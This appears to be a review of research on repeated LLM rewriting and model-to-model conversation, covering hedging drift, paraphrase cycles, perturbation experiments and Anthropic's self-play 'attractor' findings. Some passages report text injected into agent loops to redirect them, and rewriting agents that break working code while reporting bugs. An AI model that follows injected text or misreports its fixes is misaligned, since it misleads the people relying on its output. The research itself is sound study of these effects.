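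Some newer models can instead make text less certain. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They counted the qualifications that had no basis in the text the model received. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra added 1.30 of these per 100 words to paragraphs analysing results, against 0.04 in the original paragraphs. It also retracted 7.9 percent of the original claims. When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the 12 models added qualifications.

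Liao and colleagues also ran three-round chains. In one version, the model reviewed its own paragraph and then revised it. GPT-6-astra's unsupported qualifications fell from 1.87 per 100 words after the first round to 1.67 after the third, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from 0.54 to 0.70. In chains where the models only polished the text, both rates stayed at 0.05 or below. The level of certainty a chain moves toward therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and perhaps on how the model interprets the purpose of the rewriting.

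Added caution can make a text more accurate. Two PhD students compared GPT-6-astra's revisions with the full papers and found that most of its retractions corrected overstated claims, but that most of the qualifications it added were redundant.

### Viewpoints turn into frameworks

The text in Ghafouri and Ferrara's third study describes three views on how organisations should handle personal data. One is about the benefits of wide access, another about the risks, and the third about trust between institutions and the people whose data they hold. The text marks each view with a phrase such as "one perspective emphasizes", and ends by saying that every approach has drawbacks.

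After 100 steps, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the three views, and only 59 percent still acknowledged a trade-off. Words such as "framework", "pillars" and "dimensions" rose from 3.39 to 5.91 per 100 words. The version shown to readers is a numbered list of three trade-offs, including "Trust vs. Effectiveness". It covers much of the same content, but without attributing the opposing views to anyone. Readers gave it 4.85 out of 7 for presenting multiple perspectives fairly, compared with 5.90 for the original, and felt they understood the issue less well.

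Two of these measures depend on text length. A view counted as present only if at least two of its keywords appeared, which is less likely in a shorter text. The rate of framework words per 100 words can also rise when fewer of them appear. The original has about 180 words, and the version shown to readers has about 60. If that version is typical, the number of framework words fell from about six to between three and four, even though their rate rose.

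Ghafouri and Ferrara also had a model rate each text from 1, for a description of views that people hold, to 5, for an analytical framework. This rating should depend less on length. The average rose from 1.33 to 3.29, but it is misleading because few of the final texts can have scored near it. The final ratings had a standard deviation of 1.88, close to the maximum of 1.98 for that average, which is reached only if every text scores 1 or 5. So the chains must have split into two groups, with perhaps 55 to 60 percent becoming frameworks and most of the rest remaining descriptions of viewpoints.

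The fourth study tested which political arguments survive when several compete for space. One text gave four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, and another gave four about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes. Ghafouri and Ferrara classed an argument as strong if it comes readily to mind and seems relevant. In the text about the speaker, the strong arguments were about free speech and physical safety, and the weak ones about educational value and the university's reputation.

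An argument's score was the share of its eight listed words or phrases that appeared in the relayed text. Strong arguments scored 0.25 and weak ones 0.14. Arguments for and against the proposals scored about the same, 0.19 and 0.20. When each argument went through a chain alone, strong arguments had a small advantage for housing and none for the speaker. Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that relaying filters arguments by quality rather than ideology, mainly when the arguments compete.

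The word lists suggest a simpler explanation. The version of the speaker text shown to readers reduces the debate to a "four-pillar framework" of free expression, educational value, physical safety and institutional reputation, and favours none of them. The free speech list includes both "free expression" and "expression", and the safety list includes both "physical safety" and "safety". A bare mention of free expression or physical safety therefore scores 2 out of 8, while one of educational value or reputation scores 1.

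A text that names all four would thus give the strong arguments 0.25 and the weak ones 0.125, a gap of 0.125. Ghafouri and Ferrara report a gap of 0.133 for the speaker text. If most chains ended in such a list, the scoring could produce nearly the whole effect. The housing lists have a similar overlap, since "neighborhood character" also counts as "character".

The finding that the text lost balance is easier to accept, because readers noticed the change. Their agreement that the speaker text presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7. Their average support for hosting the speaker hardly changed, but they were less confident in their opinions.

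### Emotion fades unevenly

For the last study, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five versions of a post about leaving a job and moving to Seattle, from a flat announcement to one that opens with "I'M SHAKING". A model rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7. All five became calmer, but they did not converge on one score. The most intense fell from 6.75 to 3.65 and the flattest from 2.30 to 1.06. The second most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, so it ended below a post that had started at 3.16. On these figures, the endpoint still depended a good deal on the starting text, although Ghafouri and Ferrara describe an "emotional thermostat".

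They then tested posts that expressed different emotions. After 100 steps, the judging model still assigned the original emotion to 96 percent of anxious posts, 94 percent of angry ones and 89 percent of joyful ones. It labeled only 32 percent of the hopeful posts as hopeful, and most of the others as joyful. It labeled 4 percent of the disgusted posts as disgusted and 61 percent as hopeful. The model had to choose between five emotions and could not answer "none", so some of the posts it labeled hopeful may just be neutral notices about a new job.

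The rewrite for human readers changed anxious posts more than all the relaying before it. In that one step, the share that still counted as anxious dropped from 96 to 27 percent, and more than half counted as hopeful. The share of angry posts that still counted as angry fell from 94 to 59 percent. The instruction differed only in its audience and in asking the model to share the text instead of its important parts, so a property that seems stable under one instruction can be unstable under another.

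Readers also found the relayed posts less genuine. The most intense post scored 4.74 after relaying, compared with 6.02 for the original. The relayed version reported that "the user" felt excited and anxious, so readers were judging a description of someone's feelings against that person's own words.

These results seem to conflict with Acerbi and Stubbersfield's finding that ChatGPT tends to select negative content. The models are about three years apart, which may be part of the reason. Both findings could also be true, because a model can select bad news and describe it in neutral language. In their story about a flight to Australia, for example, a summary could keep the passenger with a nasty cold, drop the upgrade to business class, and use no emotional language.

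### How much depends on the instruction

Ghafouri and Ferrara always used the same relay instruction, which asked for the important parts, so their studies cannot separate the effect of that request from the effect of repetition. Other experiments help separate the two. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) had models summarise a conversation for another agent. It scored how well two kinds of content survived: the facts the next agent needed, and the phrases that qualified those facts or restricted their use, such as "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only". A score of 1 means everything survived intact.

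With summaries of various kinds, GPT-5-mini scored 0.95 on the qualifying phrases, and with a limit of 25 words it scored 0.69. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.92 to 0.56. Both models kept their scores for facts above 0.97. A tight length limit can therefore strip out qualifications in a single step while the facts get through, much as happened to the hedges in the library article. (The score combines hedges with privacy restrictions, so it does not isolate hedges.)

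Wang and colleagues also tested whether models drop these phrases because they treat them as background. When they relabelled the phrases as instructions instead of context, survival changed by no more than about 0.07 in either direction. It is still unclear why models drop the qualifications first.

A capable model can relay facts with very little loss if it is told to include all of them. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, each step had to pass on a complete set of 12 facts. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept at least 97.3 percent of them after six steps in every message format, and all of them when it was also told to copy names, numbers and codes exactly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61 to 82 percent. Six steps is a short chain, but quotes and percentages in the library article had half-lives of three steps or fewer.

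Mohamed and colleagues compared three translation prompts on 30 news articles. The loosest asked only for a translation, and the strictest told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. Stricter prompts preserved more of the original. At a temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at 1, the temperature Ghafouri and Ferrara used, it kept falling. The low-temperature results suggest that distortion need not accumulate, although Mohamed and colleagues call it unavoidable.

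Methods that protect facts may not protect certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, prompts that asked models to preserve the original level of certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it, and always choosing the most probable word made the distortion worse.

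## When does repeated rewriting settle, cycle or wander, and what can dislodge it?

When a chain's certainty score levels off, the text may have stopped changing, may be alternating between two wordings, or may be moving among many texts with similar scores. To tell these cases apart, several researchers have treated the loop as a dynamical system, meaning a system that the same rule updates repeatedly, and compared whole texts from different steps.

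### Why paraphrases alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences for 15 rounds. One original sentence said that the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, prevents 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". In GPT-4o-mini's seventh paraphrase, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" a majority from dominating the minority. In the eighth, it "acts as a protection to stop" the majority from overpowering the minority. The ninth returns to "safeguard" and differs from the seventh only in the word "simple" before "majority".

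To measure this pattern, Wang and colleagues compared each text with the one two rounds earlier:

periodicity = 1 − average of d(text(i), text(i − 2))

Here d is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. Adding "simple" and a space to the filibuster sentence takes 7 changes in 123 characters, so d is about 0.06 and that pair scores 0.94. Periodicity was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

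A text that never changed would score 1, so a high score alone doesn't prove a cycle. Neighbouring rounds must also differ more than texts two rounds apart. Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they told GPT-4o-mini to vary its vocabulary and sentence structure. Paragraphs two rounds apart differed by 0.33 on average, while a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68.

The likely reason is that paraphrasing is reversible, so a model that rewrites A as B can also rewrite B as A. Suppose a model's most probable wording of some idea is A and the next most probable is B. Given A, the model has to change something, so it produces B. Given B, it can go back to A. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the model the previous text as well as the current one and asking for a version that differed from both. The most recent wording it could reuse was then three rounds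 old, and the cycle lengthened to three steps, as this explanation predicts.

The texts also became more predictable, as measured by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each point. The perplexity of each paraphrase given the previous text fell quickly. The perplexity of the previous text given its paraphrase started much higher, because a human's wording is hard to reconstruct, but it fell to about the same level.

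Wang and colleagues found similar patterns in four other tasks. Periodicity was 0.86 for polishing, 0.83 for clarifying, 0.87 for translating between English and Chinese, and 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style. The translation and style tasks alternate between two instructions, which builds in a two-step cycle, so their scores show how well a text is preserved after a round trip.

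Repeated paraphrasing can cycle through the same words while the meaning drifts. In one of their examples, the human author calls Australia "the best country in the world" and praises its "spectacular" landscapes. In the first seven paraphrases, the landscapes are "stunning" in every odd round and "breathtaking" in every even one. Meanwhile, the claim about the country weakens in round 3 to "one of the finest places in the world", and through round 7 Australia remains only one of the most remarkable, exceptional or extraordinary places. Paraphrasing was not fully reversible here, because the weaker claim doesn't contain the information needed to restore the stronger one.

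### How robust are the cycles?

Wang and colleagues' procedure may have favoured repetition. In each round, they generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, whereas an ordinary chain keeps whatever the model samples. Keeping the least probable candidate instead weakened the cycles, but the texts strayed further from the original meaning. The researchers recommend choosing a candidate at random, which also weakened the cycles and preserved more of the meaning.

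However, if the ten candidates are independent samples, choosing one at random is the same as ordinary sampling. In that case, the remedy only removes the selection rule, and the main scores probably overstate how strongly an ordinary chain would cycle.

Changing the prompt, the model or the temperature did not end the cycles. At a temperature of 1.5 the texts varied more but still alternated, and higher temperatures produced nonsense. The alternation also continued when Wang and colleagues picked one of four prompts at random in each round. This is a weak test because the four requests, to paraphrase, rephrase, rewrite or polish, are nearly the same. The prompt that demanded more variety had a larger effect, lowering GPT-4o-mini's periodicity from 0.80 to 0.67.

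The two-step pattern also persisted when the rewriting rotated among four models. Llama3-8B assigned higher probabilities to the other models' paraphrases over successive rounds, so these models seem to favor some of the same wording.

### Loops that can stop

The scientific abstracts that GPT-5.5 revised for Wu and colleagues mostly settled instead of cycling, probably because a model asked to improve a text can leave it alone, while a model asked to paraphrase has to change it.

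How completely the abstracts settled depended on temperature. At the default setting, 94 percent of them came back unchanged at least once, but only 56 percent were unchanged in the tenth and last revision. Wu and colleagues fitted the average size of the edits with

edit size = 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where t counts revisions from zero. The first term shrinks by about 60 percent with each revision. The second is a floor, so the model goes on changing about 0.7 percent of the text however long the chain runs. They call this state a soft fixed point.

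At temperature zero, every abstract came back unchanged from at least one revision, yet 8 percent changed again in the last one. A deterministic model would have kept returning the same text after returning an abstract unchanged once, so some randomness must have remained. The argument that a chain at temperature zero must end in a fixed point or a cycle therefore holds only approximately for a commercial model.

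A rewriting loop may keep going even when the model is allowed to stop. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly look for bugs in 800 short programs, some of which were correct. The models had no record of earlier edits. They could answer that there were no bugs, but they often reported bugs in correct programs.

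In one two-step cycle, Gemini replaced the formula "l - k + 1" with "l - k", then changed it back. Its explanation for the first edit supported the formula it was removing. Cycles were more common and longer when the model could change only one passage at a time than when it rewrote the whole file.

Wang-Lin and colleagues used hidden tests to check whether each version of a program worked, which studies of prose can rarely do. Some cycles alternated between a working program and a broken one. In 15 of the 16 combinations of model, editing method, temperature and starting condition they compared, the models broke working programs at a higher rate than they repaired broken ones. So a loop's stability is not evidence that its answer is good. Both models are small, though, and neither could run the code.

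### Can the prompt alone make a loop wander?

Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, compared two prompts on one small model, DeepSeek-R1 8B, at temperature 0.8. Both chains ran for 50 steps from the sentence "Music has the power to connect people across cultures and generations." One prompt asked the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while preserving its meaning exactly. The other asked it to summarise the text in one sentence and then negate the main idea in an abstract way.

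Tacheny converted each text in a chain into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. He then measured each text's similarity to the previous one and to the starting sentence, on a scale he had calibrated against human ratings. He counted a run of texts as a cluster if each had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the one before and none was too far from the centre of the group. He allowed up to two violations in a row.

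In the rewriting chain, consecutive texts had similarities between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the starting sentence levelled off near 0.75. In the negation chain, consecutive texts mostly had similarities between 0.2 and 0.6, similarity to the starting sentence stayed mostly below 0.2, and no clusters formed. Tacheny calls the first chain contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the prompt controls which behaviour appears.

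The experiment shows that changing the prompt alone can change the behaviour. But "contractive" overstates how much the rewriting chain settled. The chain had five clusters, two or one, depending on how far a text could be from a cluster's centre and still count as part of it. The sentence also never stopped changing. It grew from 11 words to 27, and by step 50 "generations" had become "time zones". Because the experiment used only one starting sentence, it can't show whether chains from different starting points would converge.

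The evidence for wandering has a different weakness, which is that the method only counts neighbouring texts as a cluster if they are similar, so it can't detect a loop that alternates between a claim and its opposite. The chain's low similarity to its starting sentence makes it unlikely that it kept returning there, but it could have been cycling among other texts. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* also gives a similar summarise-and-negate loop on GPT-4o-mini the opposite classification, "absorbing", meaning that chains collapse into a narrow range of texts. The two experiments used different models, measurements and exact prompts, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Still, the conflict is a reason to doubt that the type of instruction alone determines whether a loop settles, cycles or wanders.

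### How large a disturbance does it take?

Testing how firmly a chain is held in place requires disturbing it, so the main experiment in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* injected text into chains at step 15 of 30 and checked where they ended up. In each chain, GPT-4o-mini kept continuing a text, with each continuation added to the earlier ones (an append update). The analysis sorted embeddings of the recent text into 12 clusters and compared each disturbed chain with an undisturbed one that started from the same text.

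The injected text came from late in another chain of the same type, so it read like a plausible continuation. Injecting about 40 tokens (some 30 words) was enough to make half the chains end in a different cluster from their twins. This estimate is imprecise (95 percent interval: 8.5 to 242 tokens) because the starting texts came from only five families of prompts.

It also makes the chains sound easier to redirect than they were. Two undisturbed twin chains ended in different clusters 35 percent of the time from random sampling alone. Injecting 400 tokens raised this to 67 percent, so the injection accounts for about 32 percentage points. Off-topic text had no clear effect, with 22 to 26 percent of chains ending in a different cluster.

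Ending somewhere different is also not the same as being knocked out of a cluster and staying out. In these chains the model could read only the latest 12,000 characters, and the injected text dropped out of view after 10 to 15 steps. At 400 tokens, 28 percent of chains left their cluster at the injection and were outside it at the end. Only 16 percent were still in the cluster that they had jumped to. (The abstract gives 36 percent for the first figure, but in the detailed counts fewer chains than that changed cluster at the injection at all.)

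When the model could read the full history, more chains left their cluster and were outside it at the end. The share was 53 percent at 400 tokens and 79 percent at 1,500. The share still in the cluster they had jumped to reached 51 percent at 1,500 tokens, then fell to 32 percent at 2,000. Most of that drop disappeared when the chains ran for another 50 steps, so it probably isn't meaningful.

The rates for large injections may be inflated. The clusters were based on only the last 4,000 characters of the text, and 1,500 tokens is about 6,000 characters. Immediately after a 1,500-token injection, those last 4,000 characters were all injected text, so an apparent jump was almost guaranteed. The exit rates also don't subtract how often an undisturbed chain changes cluster over the same steps.

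The result also depends on how the clusters are defined. In the chains with limited memory, the share that stayed in their new cluster changes from 16 percent to 10 percent with four clusters, and to 39.5 percent with density-based clustering. All three figures are below half, but they vary too much for any one of them to be taken as the strength of the attractor.

### The update rule can matter more than the model

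In a loop with a replace update, injected text overwrites the current text and becomes the whole of the next input, leaving the model no earlier text to return to. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, nearly every disturbed chain in such a loop ended in a different cluster from its twin. This apparent fragility is therefore only weak evidence about how strongly the model resists a change.

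A second version of the experiment separated the two effects. The model could read the injected text for one step, but only the model's own output went into the chain. The table gives the share of chains that ended in a different cluster from their twins, for injections of 80 and 200 tokens.

| Loop | Injected text enters the chain | Model reads it for one step only |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text, append | 54%, 70% | 40%, 36% |
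| Paraphrase, replace | 92%, 98% | 32%, 18% |
| Summarise and negate, replace | 90%, 92% | 18%, 12% |

Most of the replace loops' apparent fragility therefore came from overwriting. The figures in the last column are also close to or below the 35 percent that random sampling produced in the append loop, so a single exposure may have had little or no effect. However, each figure comes from 50 chains, and the replace loops may have a different noise level. These results suggest that, for an agent that replaces its notes with a summary, reading a misleading document once is less dangerous than copying it into the summary.

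When two instances of the model talked to each other as a curious user and a helpful assistant, inserting just five tokens of off-topic text left 62 percent of conversations in a different cluster from their twins. Larger injections did not consistently increase this rate, which was 70 percent at 20 tokens and 58 percent at 400.

This could mean that conversations are very easy to redirect. But if the size of a disturbance makes no difference, the disturbance may not be the cause, and conversations may diverge a lot without one. The 35 percent noise figure comes from the append loop, so it can't be applied to dialogue.

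All of this is evidence about one small OpenAI model from 2024, with some repetition on GPT-4.1-nano from the same company.

### When is "attractor" the right word?

Strictly defined, an attractor draws in chains from different starting points and pulls them back after a small disturbance. The certainty scores in Ghafouri and Ferrara's sweetener texts fit the first part of this definition well, since they approached the same value from above and below. The best evidence for the second part comes from Wang and colleagues, who altered 5 percent of the text after every round of paraphrasing. Replacing words with synonyms lowered periodicity only from 0.77 to 0.73, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62, so a paraphrase cycle can survive repeated small edits.

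But each text has its own paraphrase cycle, so a sentence about the filibuster and one about Australian beaches don't end up in the same place. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* tests whether a chain's final cluster can be predicted from its state at step 10. For paraphrasing, the prediction was right 90 percent of the time when the predictor had been fitted to the same families of prompts, but only 60 percent of the time on new families. Much of its success came from recognising what kind of text the chain had started with. "Cycle" or "fixed point" is a more accurate term than "attractor" for such an end state, unless other texts have been shown to move toward it.

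For the continuing loop, the same prediction was right 73 percent of the time on new families, which is stronger evidence that chains from different prompts share destinations. The evidence that displaced chains return to those destinations is weak. Of 200 chains injected with 400 tokens under limited memory, 69 changed cluster at the injection. By the end, 13 of them had returned to their original cluster, 32 were still in the new one and 24 were somewhere else. "Attractor" here therefore means a region where chains tend to spend their time, not one that a displaced chain necessarily returns to. Chains can also move from one region to another without any disturbance.

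## Where do models end up when they talk to each other freely?

A conversation between two models is an append update with no source text to preserve, and the least constrained experiments don't give the models a task either. The best-known result comes from conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

### The "spiritual bliss" state

In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (a document on the model's capabilities and risks), Anthropic describes letting two instances of the model talk to each other, with open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". The researchers were looking for behaviour that might matter if the model has welfare, and they left open whether it does.

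The conversations began with polite greetings and questions about what it is like to be an AI. In 90 to 100 percent of them, the two instances soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked and praised each other at length, in increasingly spiritual and poetic language. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, emoji, or near-empty messages that represented silence. In one example, both instances wrote "Namaste" and then exchanged stage directions about stillness.

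Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and reports that it emerged without intentional training. One proposed explanation is that each reply is slightly more enthusiastic than the one before.

The figure of 90 to 100 percent refers to talk about consciousness, not to the whole progression. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, apply it more broadly, writing that more than 90 percent of the conversations went through all the phases and ended in symbols. Anthropic's counts from 200 conversations suggest that the last phase was less uniform. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. But the most common emoji, a swirling star, appeared in only 65.5 percent of transcripts, and folded hands in 42.5 percent.

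The averages for emoji are less informative than these percentages. The transcripts contained 15 spiral emoji on average, or about 3,000 in all, but one transcript contained 2,725 of them and five out of six had none.

When Anthropic let the instances end the conversation at any time, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had usually discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual phase. That phase therefore depends partly on the experimenters keeping the conversation going. The instances may have run out of things to say, as two people might if they had to keep talking after saying goodbye.

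All of these conversations also started in nearly the same way, with two AIs greeting each other and no task, so their similar endings are weak evidence that the state draws in conversations from different starting points. Automated safety tests provide better evidence because they gave Claude Opus 4 a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13 percent of those interactions entered the bliss state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network, including dead drops and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended with Zen phrases about a "gateless gate".

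Only about 13 percent of the interactions reached the state within 50 turns, so most conversations with a task did not get there in that time. The other participant was an auditor, and in a related experiment in the same card the auditor was based on Claude. The 13 percent figure may therefore describe two Claude models talking, and it doesn't show how often the state appears with human users.

Anthropic used an automated screen to look for extreme happiness or joy in 250,000 conversations between early human testers and an intermediate version of the model. The screen flagged 1,787 conversations, about 70 of which were exuberant philosophical exchanges about consciousness. It would have missed calmer conversations on the same subject, but the subject seems to have rarely produced this kind of exuberance when a person was guiding the conversation.

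### Later Claude models ended elsewhere

For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, Anthropic ran the test on several generations of models. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns with another instance of itself, starting from different wordings of "You may act freely in this open-ended context". Anthropic then compared the dominant topics and how the conversations ended.

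| Model | Most common topic | Characteristic ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | Single emoji, about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its experience, 50% | Circular talk about ending, 55% |

The bliss state no longer appeared from the 4.5 generation onward. In one Mythos Preview conversation, two instances discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, then wrote a sonnet about a function that calls itself. Near the end, one promised to let the next symbol be the last word. The other thanked it and made the same promise, and they kept saying goodbye.

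The card and its predecessor give different figures for how often Claude Opus 4 discusses consciousness, but they can both be true. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary that includes approximate values from the newer card's charts, lists consciousness as the dominant topic in about 35 percent of that model's conversations. The older card reports that 90 to 100 percent turned to consciousness and related questions. The older figure counts every conversation in which the subject came up, while the newer one counts only those in which it was the dominant topic. A conversation with five turns on consciousness and 25 of gratitude and poetry would count under the older measure but probably not the newer one. The prompts were also worded differently.

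The share of conversations that ended in bliss is hard to compare for a similar reason. The 2025 description counted emoji and silence as signs of bliss, but the 2026 analysis treats a collapse into emoji and an exchange of blank messages as separate endings. So the 32 percent for Opus 4.1 may not be a decline from the "most" that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.

The change in topic is also smaller than it looks. Consciousness was the dominant topic in 72 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5 percent of Mythos Preview's. But in a typical Mythos Preview conversation, one instance opens by asking what the other's experience is like and requesting an unrehearsed answer. Anthropic classed such conversations as uncertainty. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* classifies roughly another 30 percent of this model's conversations as introspection. If so, about 80 percent were still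 mainly about the model's own inner life, and most of those would probably have met the broad description in the 2025 card. The evidence that conversations end differently is stronger.

In every generation, the conversations tended to run out of new material. Anthropic noticed that some began with a small task the instances had invented, but the task faded within a few turns. The instances then either tried to end the conversation or started repeating themselves, and what they repeated depended on the model.

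A conversation can shrink like this even without a second model. When a user kept sending Mythos Preview only "hi", it typically spent about seven turns remarking on the pattern. It then produced a serial story, or something similar, that grew over 50 to 100 turns, often with a recurring cast of animals. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or a "hi". The conversations followed this similar course even though their stories differed.

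Three later Anthropic system cards, for Mythos 5 (June 2026), Opus 5 (July 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), list no section on open-ended self-play, so they provide no comparable figures for the newer models.

### Informal tests of other companies' models

Hobbyists have had models from many companies talk to copies of themselves, and these conversations often end on more mundane subjects or in repetition. In informal 30-turn tests from February 2026, GPT-5.2 tended to move toward engineering, while Trinity Large and several versions of the open model OLMo repeated themselves word for word. When someone tried the same set-up with GPT-4o, it gave advice on consulting stakeholders about AI in schools, and each reply elaborated on the six steps in the previous one.

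The tests also show how easily an effect of the set-up can be mistaken for a property of the model. The stated system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of the conversation) told each model only that it was a helpful assistant, yet the instances of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the start as if they knew that both were AIs. One reader suspected that the experiment had actually used a different prompt, which described the situation. Telling a model that it is talking to another AI suggests a topic, so such a prompt could have influenced what the models discussed. The same concern applies to Anthropic's examples, where the first message already greets another AI.

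In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 said it had been a human facilitator all along. The experimenter had seen this only once, which is too little to call it an attractor. The statement began with a label for a human speaker, similar to the one in Claude's chat template, the hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is, so the model may simply have continued the transcript as the wrong speaker. When the experimenter continued the conversation and asked the model whether it was a human or Claude, it said it was Claude.

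Another reader compressed the transcript files to measure repetition, since repetitive text compresses more. The file for Trinity Large shrank 57-fold and most other self-play files shrank at least 9-fold, but the files for pairs of different models shrank only 3- or 4-fold. Mixing models may therefore reduce repetition. However, the files may not have held equal numbers of conversations, and a file with several similar conversations compresses more than a file with one.

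### Does each model have its own endpoint in a debate?

Ko and Geiping ran a more controlled comparison, in which models debated 20 controversial social and policy topics. Each debate opened with a neutral statement. One agent then had to support the proposal and the other to oppose it for 20 turns, each with a list of reasons for its side. Some debates paired a model with itself (self-play), and others paired two different models, which Ko and Geiping call mixed play. They used seven models, mostly small or inexpensive, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1.

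To compare debates on different subjects, the researchers converted every message into an embedding and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, which left how the message differed from others on the same subject. In self-play, the models started close together and drifted apart over the turns, each toward its own region. This gradual separation suggests attractors, because a recognisable style alone could set a model's messages apart from the first turn.

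Ko and Geiping measured how distinct the regions were with a basin separation score:

S = (average squared distance to the nearest other model's endings) / (spread of the model's own endings)

An ending here is the embedding of a debate's last message, and the spread is the average squared distance of a model's endings from their centre. Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron, a small Nvidia model, to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take any score above 1 as a sign that a model's region is separate from its neighbour's.

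However, the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each set. The score is therefore the same as

S = 1 + (spread of the other model's endings + squared distance between the centres) / (spread of the model's own endings)

Two models whose endings overlapped completely and had the same spread would score 2. Four of the eight published scores are below that, including those for Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. If all the models' endings had the same centre, at most one score could be above 2, but the other four all are. The scores are therefore evidence that some models end in different places, but not that every model has a separate region.

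Other checks in the paper are more convincing. Conversations from different models still separated when both agents had the neutral role of "discussant", so the adversarial roles did not create the pattern. Repeated runs with three random seeds ended in similar regions, and a different embedding model gave similar results. These checks support the claim that a model's conversations have characteristic endings, although the endings also vary with the topic.

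### How much does one model pull another?

In mixed debates, the two models usually ended closer together than in self-play. Ko and Geiping measured this with

contraction = 1 − (distance between endings in the mixed debate) / (distance between self-play endings)

Over 17 pairings, the distance between two models' endings was on average 23.6 percent smaller in a mixed debate than in self-play. This contraction ranged from 68.0 percent for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3 percent for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart.

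Some contraction is likely even if neither model adopts the other's habits. The last two messages of a mixed debate probably discuss the same points because they belong to the same conversation. The two self-play endings come from separate conversations, which may have taken the topic in different directions. Subtracting the topic's average doesn't remove this difference.

To find out which model moved, Ko and Geiping drew a line from where a model ended in self-play to where its partner did, then measured how far along that line the model ended in the mixed debate. A pull of 0 means the model made no progress toward its partner's ending, and 1 means it went the whole way. They also measured how far the model strayed from the line, as a fraction of the line's length.

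| Model | Partners in the published pairings | Pull toward partner | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0.266 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0.540 | 0.869 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 5 | 0.588 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 | 0.665 | 0.788 |

Claude Haiku had the lowest pull of all the models, and Ko and Geiping describe it as a resistant attractor. It moved less than its partner in all five pairings. The margin was wide against Nemotron, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, but only 0.04 against Qwen 3.5.

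GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, and the study describes it as especially malleable. But it appears in only one published pairing, with GPT-4o mini, another small model from the same company. Its score may reflect that pairing more than how it would respond to other models.

Random variation can also look like a pull toward the partner. If one of Nemotron's self-play debates ends with a digression about school buses and the partner's doesn't, the line from Nemotron's ending to the partner's runs partly from "school buses" to "no school buses". Another Nemotron debate would probably lack the digression whoever the partner was, but the measure would count its absence as movement toward the partner. Models with more variable endings will therefore tend to look more malleable. Variation can't explain all of the measured pull, since Gemini Flash's endings varied little compared with their distance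 from other models' endings, but its pull was still 0.540.

All four models in the table moved further sideways than toward their partners. Part of the sideways movement is probably random variation too, but it means that one model can be pulled strongly toward another without the two ending up much closer together. Nemotron moved much further toward Claude Haiku's ending than Haiku moved toward Nemotron's, yet the two finished only 4 percent closer than in self-play.

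### Habits that pass between models

Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score every turn from 0 to 1 on eight traits, such as agreement, flattery and metacommentary (remarks about the conversation itself). They did this because distances between embeddings don't show what the models picked up from each other.

In self-play, Claude Haiku averaged 0.331 for metacommentary, the highest of any model, and Qwen 3.5 was second with 0.116. Anthropic also found that Claude Haiku most often discussed the conversation itself when it had no task. The two groups used different prompts, so this tendency is more likely to be a property of the model.

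Grok 4.1 argued the most, with the highest rebuttal score and the lowest agreement score (0.123). Nemotron scored 0.837 for agreement and only 0.028 for rebuttal, even though its two instances had been assigned opposite sides.

The researchers then compared how often a model showed each trait with a given partner and in self-play:

transfer = average score with that partner − average score in self-play

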